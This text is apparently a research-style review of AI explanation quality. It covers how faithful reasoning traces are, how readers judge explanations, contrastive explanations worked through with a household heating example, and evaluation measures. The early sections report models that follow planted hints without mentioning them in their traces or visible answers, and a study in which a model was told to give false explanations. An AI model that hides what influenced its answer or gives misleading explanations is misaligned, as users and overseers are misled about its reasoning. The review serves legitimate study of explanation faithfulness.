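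Models differ widely by either method. The judge's rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size. Someone who wants to rely on a particular model's traces therefore needs results for that model.

The text a user sees beside the answer leaves out even more. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and visible answers separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked". In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, only the trace contained such a word. Both texts did in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B followed hints 819 times, and none of its visible answers in those cases contained any of these words. The keyword lists also included ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation", which may turn up in a long trace by chance, so the percentages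 are rough. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a reader who sees only the visible explanation will often miss an influence that the trace would reveal.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. Any explanation in words has to leave out most of what happens in a network, which may include the hint. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose traces failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. Then they replaced each of these traces with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so traces that didn't mention the hint could still affect the answer. They also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least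 once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the metadata.

This is a fair objection to the claim that traces without the hint are worthless, but it is less reassuring for a household that reads only one trace. If the assistant favoured the heat pump because it was listed first, the household needs that trace to include the fact, since the other 15 attempts don't help.

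### Whether the answer depends on the steps

Even a complete trace might have no effect on the answer. To test this, researchers change or remove steps and see what happens.

The most precise recent measurement comes from *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026). They gave two small models puzzles made of invented words, where each step finds the word needed for the next. For each step, they prepared a second version of the puzzle that led to a different word. They then copied the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from the second version into the first, where the model had written that step. The text stayed the same, so any change in the answer had to come from the activations. In the larger model, Qwen3-4B, the answer switched to the predicted alternative in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they inserted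 the activations at a random position.

They also ran the more common test, editing the written word, and the answer changed in 88.2% of cases. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the original steps. In the smaller model, only 54.8% of steps passed the activation test, and the rate fell from 68.4% in two-step puzzles to 29.7% in six-step ones.

The figure was much lower for medical questions. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Afolabi and colleagues deleted reasoning steps one at a time. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer, and they improved it about as often as they made it worse. This is consistent with the puzzle result, because a diagnosis may have several sufficient reasons, and the model still has the information in a deleted sentence if a later one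 repeats it. Deleting single steps therefore can't show whether a step is redundant or useless.

Another approach is to cut a trace short and ask for the answer immediately. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, did this after every sentence, with three models and four sets of problems. They kept only traces that had substantially raised the model's confidence in its answer. Typically, a single sentence took the model from low confidence to its final answer. This sentence came around the middle of the trace on average, but its position varied by model. Gemma-4-26B often reached its answer after 13–23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

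Much of the remaining text looked like careful rechecking. Scalena and colleagues tested whether it mattered by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survived changes before the turning point | Answer survived changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later steps have little to no influence. That is slightly too strong, since heavy changes to those steps still altered more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison also favours their conclusion, because when they altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the turning point, so the model had no later text to help it recover. Still, a reader who finds ten lines of rechecking shouldn't count them as ten more reasons to believe the answer.

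Harder questions may produce more informative traces. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared small classifiers, trained to predict a model's final answer from its activations, with a second language model that could only read the trace. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the classifiers could predict the answer long before the second model could. On the harder GPQA questions, the two predictions improved at more similar rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Scalena and colleagues, however, found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty. Boppana and colleagues also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the predicted answer shifted a lot. Such passages may therefore indicate that the model was uncertain at some stage, even if a particular recheck changed nothing.

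Occasionally the text and the activations indicate different answers. In one example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B wrote a calculation for a physics question and arrived at 0.5 metres per second. The correct value was 1.58, and the model's internal state assigned the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout all 15 steps.

These results rule out a general answer to whether traces are faithful. Most steps may matter in a task where each step depends on the previous one, but few may matter in a recall question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing any trace used as evidence of reasoning, and treats the trace as weak evidence if changing it doesn't change the answer.

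### What readers notice

Readers can't run such tests and must go by the text. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. The researchers had told the model to falsify some of its explanations. When participants rated each response separately, they trusted the false explanations about as much as the others, and the average rating was close to 4 out of 5. They placed the false explanations lower when they ranked several responses side by side, but in ordinary use people see one explanation at a time.

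This study shows only how people react to deliberate falsehoods. The researchers assumed that the other explanations reflected the model's reasoning but could not confirm this. The task of choosing a headline also leaves little to check.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice faulty steps. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation with a model's moral verdict and reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and inserted one kind of error in the rest. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

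| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error inserted | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants found missing steps the hardest errors to spot, probably because there is no text to point to. Missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which would make the low detection rate less worrying. But participants who missed an error of any kind trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

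Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident one. Trust hardly changed. The effect on error reporting is modest, and moral verdicts are an unusually difficult test because people can't look up the right answer.

Length has a similar drawback. In one experiment from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 participants estimated the probability that a model's answer was correct. They saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version was a sentence of about 9 words, such as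 "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability as the chance that a participant gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the 9-word versions, a difference too small to mean much.

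Expressed certainty also had a strong effect, which can be useful. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability. With these responses, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and distinguished right from wrong answers better than they did with ordinary explanations. The models are old, but the main reason for the length effect probably still applies. Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the explanations, so an extra 80 words added nothing they could test.

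### Explanations that let readers verify the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's recommendation. They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI system reports only that there is a way out, the user must either believe it or solve the maze. If the system draws the path, the user can trace it and check whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the system found it.

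Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five cases where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, users did as well with just the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern supports Fok and Weld's theory but doesn't really test it, because they classified the studies themselves after the results were known.

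In a second maze, the question is which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing only the path to the recommended exit won't help much, because the user can't tell whether another exit is nearer. They expect drawing the shortest paths to all three exits to help, though the user would still have to trust that each path is the shortest to its exit. The heating table makes a similar comparison. The heat pump's four contributions are like a single path, and the other two totals complete the comparison, but the household can recalculate every total for itself.

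A mathematical proof fits the argument best. To prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, we can write them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b + 2, which equals 2(a + b + 1), and twice a whole number is even. Anyone who knows some algebra can check each step. If the steps are valid, the conclusion holds even if the writer guessed it first and invented the proof later. If a step is faulty, the proof fails, but the conclusion may still be true.

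The calculation lets the household confirm that the heat pump wins with these scores and weights, but not that the scores and weights are right. The weights are the household's own preferences, so it can judge those itself. The scores need outside evidence, such as an installer's quote for the purchase price. Checking the sum takes a few minutes with four criteria but would be impractical with 400. Fok and Weld point out that the weights of a large linear model may be a faithful explanation that nobody has time to check.

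Medical recommendations are harder. Swartout's digitalis program lowered the dose for a patient with high calcium, and an explanation of that advice might have four steps:

1. The patient's calcium is above the normal range. A doctor can check this against the laboratory report.
2. High calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. A doctor can look this up, but most patients would have to take it on trust.
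3. The dose should therefore be multiplied by 0.75. The multiplication is easy to check, but nothing in the previous steps shows why the factor is 0.75 and not 0.8.
4. The patient will do better on the lower dose. Nobody can verify this in advance, and a good recommendation may still turn out badly.

So the doctor can verify part of the recommendation, and the explanation is useful because it separates that part from the rest. Fok and Weld accept that verification is a matter of degree, and that an explanation may help just by making verification easier. They are less optimistic about explanations that only show which features influenced a model. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to be suspicious, but a highlight inside the lung wouldn't confirm the diagnosis.

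Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. This seems right for the proof and the heating sum. But for the medical advice, the doctor must rely on the system for anything the steps leave unverified, such as the factor of 0.75, so it matters where that factor came from.

### Writing steps that readers can check one by one

The evidence on readers and traces suggests the following rules, although no experiment has tested them as a set.

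1. Tell readers whether the steps are a log, a trace or an argument written after the answer, because they can't tell from the text.
2. Put one claim in each step and give its source, which may be a measurement, a document, the user's own preference or an earlier step.
3. Include every option on which the conclusion depends. "The highest total" needs all the totals.
4. Use a layout in which a gap is visible. A missing contribution leaves an empty cell in a table, but a paragraph without it reads smoothly.
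5. Attach any doubt to the step it concerns, and delete words such as "clearly" and "obviously".
6. Mention a check only if it used a different method or different information. Doing the same sum twice gives the reader little extra reason to believe it.
7. Cut any sentence that readers need neither to follow the argument nor to check it.
8. Before relying on the steps as a report, change an input and see whether the system's answer changes as they imply.

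Asking another language model to look for missing steps is useful but unreliable. Park and colleagues found that a model prompted specifically to look for omissions caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

Here is a sentence that breaks several of these rules:

> The heat pump is clearly the cheapest to run, which more than makes up for its purchase price.

It sounds reasonable, and many readers would accept it. The same reasoning in separate steps looks like this, with the systems always in the order heat pump, pellet boiler, gas boiler:

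1. Running cost contributes 3.2, 2.8 and 1.6 points.
2. Purchase price contributes 0.9, 1.5 and 2.7, which brings the totals to 4.1, 4.3 and 4.3.
3. Emissions contribute 1.8, 1.4 and 0.4, which brings the totals to 5.9, 5.7 and 4.7.
4. Noise contributes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which brings the totals to 6.4, 6.2 and 5.5.

Step 2 shows that the sentence is false. After running cost and purchase price are counted, the heat pump ranks last, and it takes the lead only when emissions are added.

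## Writing a contrastive explanation

The running totals cover all three heating systems, but a household that has always heated with gas may only want to know why the assistant didn't recommend another gas boiler. The answer is just the differences between two rows of the table, the one for the recommended system and the one for the gas boiler. These differences are easy to find, but it is harder to know which alternative the household has in mind. Even an accurate explanation can be useless if it uses the wrong alternative.

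### What a why-question leaves out

When a priest asked the bank robber Willy Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2018) takes the story from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. Sutton had explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

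The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same point in 1980 with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Adam's hunger explains why he ate it rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over the other fruits. If the question is why Adam ate it and Satan didn't, hunger answers it only if Satan wasn't hungry. Van Fraassen concluded that such a question is ambiguous until someone supplies its contrast class, the set of alternatives that did not come true.

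"Why a heat pump?" is ambiguous in the same way. The household may mean "rather than a gas boiler", "rather than a pellet boiler" or "rather than keeping the boiler we have". The assistant can't answer the question about the old boiler from its table, because nobody has scored that boiler.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton argues that a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He calls this the difference condition. In one of his examples, Smith has paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones does not. Syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis if only Smith had it. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis but doesn't explain the contrast.

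It rules out two kinds of answer that can pass for contrastive explanations. In the first, the writer explains the fact and then points out that it excluded the foil. For example, an assistant might write that the heat pump beat the gas boiler because the heat pump had the highest total and only one system could win. That sentence would fit any losing system, whatever its scores, so it is a direct explanation with the foil's name added. This method also fails for Smith and Jones, because Smith's illness did not protect Jones.

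The other faulty answer cites a cause of the fact alone, even though the foil has an equivalent. The philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979, and explained this by saying that Monash had invited him. He thought the invitation explained his choice because it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, but it wouldn't explain his choice. Similarly, a grant for heat pumps doesn't explain why the assistant prefers a heat pump to a pellet boiler if pellet boilers get an equal grant.

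Lipton left open what to do when there are several differences and some favour the foil, as is the case with most recommendations. The heat pump is cheaper to run than the gas boiler but costs more to buy, and listing these differences doesn't show which should count for more.

### Whether every question has a foil

Miller holds that people always want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even if they mention only what happened. His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was equally a reason to do that.

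Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, disagree. They think that some questions come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and that a good answer to these traces an unbroken chain of causes. In their view, people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. They also distinguish three kinds of contrast, which would look like this in the heating example:

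- Within one case: why did the assistant recommend a heat pump to us rather than a gas boiler?
- Between cases: why did it recommend a heat pump to us and a gas boiler to our neighbours?
- Over time: why did it recommend a heat pump today and a pellet boiler last week?

The answer depends on the kind of contrast. In Lipton's example of a famine in India, a drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries. For the heating advice, a comparison with the neighbours requires their scores and weights, and one with last week requires last week's, but the assistant may not have kept either.

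The question about the neighbours raises another objection, because its fact and foil are compatible. The assistant could have recommended heat pumps to both households, but "rather than" suggests that only one of two things could happen. Gijsbers sets compatible contrasts aside as a different matter, while Lipton builds his theory on them. He argues that Jones stands in for Smith as he would have been without the disease, which nobody can observe. He thinks this is why the question sounds as if the two outcomes excluded each other. If he is right, a household that asks about its neighbours mainly wants to know what is special about its own case.

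Some philosophers also doubt that contrastive explanations are a separate kind. On one version of this view, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we explain why P happened and why Q didn't. Lipton replies, as Gijsbers reports, that his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went out that evening, so we can explain a contrast without explaining the fact. Gijsbers adds a more drastic case. Someone keeps sticking a knife into his hand and explains that putting the hand in a fire would hurt even more, which is a good reason to prefer the knife to the fire but not a reason to do either.

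The same limit applies to advice. A true explanation of why the heat pump is better than the gas boiler would still be true if the household could afford neither. Gijsbers concludes that contrastive explanations are parts of a fuller, non-contrastive explanation that nobody can ever give completely. For this small decision, the full heating table comes fairly close to that fuller explanation, because the household can use it to work out every contrast between the three systems.

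A system that can't find a foil may as well give a direct explanation. It could use not-P as the foil, but Miller reports Lipton's argument that an answer to "Why P rather than not-P?" would have to include all the causes of P.

### How a counterfactual explanation differs

Part of the confusion between contrastive and counterfactual explanations comes from the word "counterfactual", which some writers also use for the foil. Miller keeps the two apart. A foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual in his sense is a hypothetical case in which a cause is absent. A household that expected a gas boiler could receive either of these explanations:

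- Contrastive: the heat pump beats the gas boiler because its advantages in running cost and emissions (3.0 points) outweigh its disadvantages in purchase price and noise (2.1 points).
- Counterfactual: the gas boiler would have won if it had scored 7 for running cost instead of 4.

Both are true, but the counterfactual is one of several. The gas boiler would also have won if it had scored 7 for emissions instead of 2, or if the household had moved slightly more than 0.1 of weight from running cost to purchase price. Someone has to choose which of these changes to mention. But once the foil, the scores and the weights are fixed, there is only one set of differences. Lipton discusses a related problem with reasoning backwards from a different outcome to its causes. If a match had not lit, we could not tell whether anyone would have struck it.

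If a change makes the recommended option lose, the new winner may not be the foil. If the heat pump's score for running cost dropped from 8 to 5, its total would be 5.2, below the gas boiler's 5.5. But the pellet boiler would then win with 6.2, so the household couldn't learn from this counterfactual what would make the assistant recommend gas.

Counterfactuals are most useful when they concern something the user can change. The household can't make gas cheaper, but it can reconsider its weights. The contrastive explanation helps it decide whether to do so by showing what it would gain and lose.

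### Filtering an agent's reasons

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a method that starts with everything that explains an action, then removes whatever doesn't help explain why the agent took that action rather than the foil. The method is for belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents, programs that choose actions using explicit goals and beliefs. A programmer sets out the agent's options as a tree, with the main goal at the top, the ways of achieving it below and single actions at the ends of the branches.

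In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. The coffee in the kitchen is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has decent free coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. The coffee from the shop is good but expensive. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. The full explanation of why it fetched its own card has six factors, but if a user asks why it didn't fetch a colleague's card instead, the explanation includes only two of them.

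| Factor | Kind | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Goal | No, either card would have served this goal |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No, this was a condition for kitchen coffee with either card |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No, this concerns where to get coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Preference | Yes |
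| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Preference | No, this concerns where to get coffee |

The filter works as follows:

1. Find the place in the tree where the route to the fact separates from the route to the foil. Here it is the choice of card.
2. Remove every goal that lies above both actions.
3. Keep the conditions that the action itself required, and remove those of earlier actions. Winikoff's reason is that a user who asks about this action has no quarrel with the ones before it.
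4. Remove beliefs and preferences that belong to choices higher up the tree.
5. Put the rest into words: the agent fetched its own card because it had one and preferred it to a colleague's.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. Suppose the user asks why the agent didn't go to the shop. The routes to the card and the shop separate at the top of the tree, so all six factors stay under Winikoff's rules. One of them is that Ann was out, which has nothing to do with the shop.

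Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are. He compared the full and contrastive explanations for every action and every valid foil, meaning an action that could have been the first step of a different option at the same choice. Once the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive one stayed roughly the same, so the difference kept growing. Step 3 accounts for at least part of this, because each earlier action in a long plan can add conditions to the full explanation, and the filter removes them all. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter in two ready-made trees, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

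A filter can only shorten an explanation, so the interesting result is how much shorter it gets, but counting factors doesn't show whether the useful ones remain. In one of the scenarios Winikoff wrote for a user experiment, a search-and-rescue drone has agreed to guide a responder, but its battery is low and it flies towards a charging station. The full explanation includes the low battery. The contrastive one, which takes charging the battery as the foil, gives only the reason that the drone was not at the charging station. It omits the low battery because that is a reason for charging as well as for flying to the charger. Anyone who wonders why the drone has left the responder needs that reason, and participants tended to prefer the full explanation in this scenario.

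### Subtracting weighted scores

The other procedure suits systems that add up weighted scores, as the heating assistant does. Buçinca and colleagues used it for a system that recommended one of seven exercises to fictional people. It has four steps:

1. A task model chooses the fact. It scores each exercise for intensity, goals and preferences, and weights the scores in a way learned from an expert's rankings.
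2. A second model, trained on the choices of laypeople, chooses the foil.
3. For each criterion, the program subtracts the foil's weighted score from the fact's. A positive result favours the fact, a negative one favours the foil, and the program ignores any criterion with a result of zero.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the remaining criteria into prose.

One of the fictional people is Natalie, who is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends Pilates, with resistance training as the foil. According to its explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

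GPT-4 also has to add the everyday knowledge that connects a criterion to the person. For example, if running beats Pilates on cardio for someone who wants to lose weight, GPT-4 has to add that running is a cardio exercise and that cardio helps with weight loss. It has little room to invent reasons, because the earlier steps fix the options and the criteria. One of the researchers read all the explanations and found that GPT-4 sometimes mixed up indoor and outdoor preferences but made no other major errors. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could check a large system this way.

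If a system chooses by weighted scores, the score differences are both a justification and a faithful report of how it chose, because the same numbers decided the result. A very similar sentence would only be a post-hoc argument if it came from a language model that a developer had asked to compare the two options.

Here is the subtraction for the heating advice.

| Criterion | Heat pump minus gas boiler | Heat pump minus pellet boiler |
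|---|---|---|
| Running cost | 3.2 − 1.6 = +1.6 | 3.2 − 2.8 = +0.4 |
| Purchase price | 0.9 − 2.7 = −1.8 | 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6 |
| Emissions | 1.8 − 0.4 = +1.4 | 1.8 − 1.4 = +0.4 |
| Noise | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Net difference | +0.9 | +0.2 |

In words, the two contrasts could be:

> The gas boiler is cheaper to buy and quieter, but the heat pump is cheaper to run and has lower emissions, and those advantages matter more with your weights.

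> The pellet boiler is cheaper to buy, but the heat pump is cheaper to run and has lower emissions, which count for more under your weights.

These sentences are nearly identical, although the lead over the gas boiler is more than four times the lead over the pellet boiler. The procedure of Buçinca and colleagues has the same weakness, because GPT-4 receives the names of the criteria on each side but not the sizes of the differences. Their instructions also favour the fact. GPT-4 has to acknowledge the foil's advantages in the opening sentence, then write a bullet point for each criterion on which the fact is better and for no others. In the gas contrast, running cost and emissions would each get a bullet point, while purchase price, the largest difference in the column, would get only a mention in the opening sentence. A writer can avoid both problems by including the numbers and giving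 each side the same amount of detail.

### What each contrast leaves out

A household that reads only the contrast with gas can't tell that the pellet boiler is 0.2 points behind the heat pump. The reasons in that contrast also apply to the pellet boiler, which beats the gas boiler by 0.7 points, again with advantages in running cost (+1.2) and emissions (+1.0). The explanation therefore gives a household good reason to give up gas, but hardly any reason to choose a heat pump over a pellet boiler.

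The 0.9-point lead is also less secure than it looks. The heat pump's scores for running cost and purchase price are so far from the gas boiler's that moving 0.09 of weight from running cost to purchase price cancels the lead. That is only slightly more than the 0.07 needed to cancel the much smaller lead over the pellet boiler. To show how firm a recommendation is, a writer should therefore give the change in weights that would reverse it, as well as the margin in points.

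The pellet contrast has the opposite fault, because it shows the near tie but omits what the two systems share. Running cost is the main reason for the heat pump's high total, but the pellet boiler does almost as well on it, so only 0.4 of the 3.2 points appear in the contrast. The contrast also omits shared drawbacks such as noise, on which both systems score 5 and the gas boiler scores 8. A light sleeper who reads only the pellet contrast won't learn that both leading systems are noisier than gas.

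### Choosing the foil

Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil themselves, for example by asking "Why did you do X instead of F?" The heating assistant could offer a menu labelled "Compare with". In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants instead chose an exercise before they saw the advice, and the system used their choice as the foil. When the choice matched the advice, there was no foil, so the system gave a direct explanation.

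Asking users for an alternative fails when they have none in mind, or when they want to compare the advice with something the system hasn't scored, such as keeping the old boiler. Developers can usually see this in their records, because users leave the menu untouched, pick the top option or type in one that isn't listed. Asking has a drawback even when it works, because earlier studies cited by Buçinca and colleagues found that people generally dislike getting an AI system's advice after they have made their own decision.

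A system can predict what the user would have chosen instead of asking. Buçinca and colleagues trained their model of laypeople on 100 choices by 20 people. Given pairs of exercises, it correctly predicted which one people preferred 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's choices varied too much for a single model to do very well, so the researchers suggest training one for each user. Where professionals follow guidelines, as in medicine, they suggest using the recommended treatment as the foil. Miller mentions gestures and eye movements as further clues.

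Sometimes the best prediction is that the user would agree with the system. When Buçinca and colleagues compared their expert and lay models on 50 new characters, the two models chose the same exercise for 60% of them. When the choices matched, the experiment used the lay model's second choice as the foil. Participants still saw it described as what "many people" would choose, although the model had predicted a different choice.

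If a user reads the explanation and then asks about a different alternative, the predicted foil was probably wrong. But a user choosing the foil doesn't show that the prediction was right. When participants rejected the advice, they were more likely to pick an exercise if the screen had named it as the foil, even when the researchers had selected that foil at random. A fair test has to compare the predictions with choices people make before they see any foil.

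Using the model's own runner-up as the foil requires no information about the user, and Buçinca and colleagues report that existing methods commonly do something similar. In their exercise task, the runner-up differed from the predicted human choice 35–40% of the time. For the heating advice, the runner-up is the pellet boiler, but a household that has never considered pellets would probably still want to know about gas. Still, only this foil shows how close the result is, so the runner-up is worth mentioning whenever the margin is small.

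The remaining option is to cover every valid foil. If a user asks why the agent did something but doesn't name an alternative, Winikoff's method keeps each factor that separates the action from at least one valid foil. The explanation may then be as long as the direct one. In the coffee example, going to the shop is a valid foil that keeps all six factors by itself. In the heating example, the gas boiler is quieter, so the explanation has to include noise again and mentions all four criteria. A developer can detect this problem by comparing the lengths of the contrastive and direct explanations.

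Even the list of valid foils may not include the one the user has in mind. In another of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." The foil was throwing the pancake to flip it. Participants preferred the full explanation, which included the fact that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that they didn't see throwing as a likely alternative. Many probably wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment, but the short explanation didn't name its foil, so they had to guess which question it answered.

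The foil and the advice may also both be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues simulated their task model to control its mistakes. Whenever it gave wrong advice, the predicted foil was also wrong, so participants shown that foil read a comparison of two poor choices. Nobody can detect this from the comparison, because one wrong answer may be better than another. The user needs to see the other options, which is a reason to link a contrastive explanation to the full table.

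If the household has told the assistant that it expected a gas boiler, the assistant could combine the user's foil with the runner-up:

> The heat pump scores 0.9 points higher than the gas boiler. It is cheaper to run (+1.6) and emits less (+1.4), but it costs more to buy (−1.8) and is noisier (−0.3). The pellet boiler is only 0.2 points behind the heat pump.

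## Measuring whether an explanation worked

A household could find that last explanation clear and fair and still buy the wrong heating system, because it wouldn't reveal a misread score. Whether an explanation works depends on what it is for. Shymanski et al. (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, describe three levels of evaluation (satisfaction, comprehension and the joint performance of person and machine) and stress that the measure should fit the system's goal. These are the main measures:

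| Measure | What participants do | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or preference | Rate an explanation or pick a favourite | Whether people like it | Whether they decide better with it |
| Felt understanding | Rate how well they understand the system | How confident they are | Whether that confidence is justified |
| Prediction | Say what the system will output next | Whether they can anticipate its behaviour | Whether they notice its mistakes |
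| Unaided performance | Solve new cases without the system | What they have learned about the task | How well they use the system's advice |
| Time taken | Read and decide while a clock runs | What the explanation costs them | Whether the time was well spent |
| Acceptance of right and wrong answers | Accept or reject answers that the researchers have already checked | Whether they rely on the system appropriately | Whether they understand how it works |

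### Satisfaction and preference

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define satisfaction as how far users feel that they understand the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users score from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), so the total can range from 8 to 40. In short, the statements are:

1. I understand how the system works.
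2. The explanation is satisfying.
3. It has sufficient detail.
4. It seems complete.
5. It tells me how to use the system.
6. It is useful to my goals.
7. It shows me how accurate the system is.
8. It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to.

Users can give an overview a high score on the fourth statement even if it is incomplete. On the eighth statement, users rate their own judgment, which researchers could test directly by showing them some wrong answers.

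The evidence for the scale is limited. Answers to the statements were consistent with one another, but only eight people took part in the test of whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a difference just short of significance at the usual 5% level. An average of 42.75 is higher than the published scale allows, so the raters may have used a longer draft. The bad explanations contained irrelevant details and false statements but still averaged above the neutral score of 24, so a score of 30 on its own is poor evidence that an explanation is good.

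Ratings of an explanation's different qualities may not measure those qualities separately. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of satisfaction, trust, completeness, fairness and other qualities across 30 scenarios. Explanations rated highly on one quality were usually rated highly on most of the others, so a high rating for completeness may just mean that people liked the explanation.

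People may also prefer the explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether the fat content was above a given percentage. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three-quarters of the time. For half of the plates, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised, and for each of the others, it showed four plates it had identified as similar. Of the 65 participants who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and they also trusted the AI more with them. But when the advice was wrong, participants answered correctly 48% of the time with the lists and 63% with the similar plates. The researchers suspect that the lists took more effort to check, so people followed the advice.

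Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. In the exam-question study by Palod and colleagues, participants judged each answer and then said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They accepted 87% of the answers whose reasoning traces they then called helpful and 36% of those whose traces they called unhelpful, but they judged answers correctly less often when they called the trace helpful (56%, compared with 67%). Some participants may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

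### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content. The idea comes from an experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said "because I have to make copies".

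Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, repeated this with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that mentioned calorie needs and the app's certainty, and ten saw sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

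Afterwards, participants answered eight questions about trust and understanding on a five-point scale. The median ratings for the empty and real explanations were equal on six questions, and the real explanations scored one point higher on the other two. On whether participants felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, both groups had a median of 4, compared with 3 without explanations.

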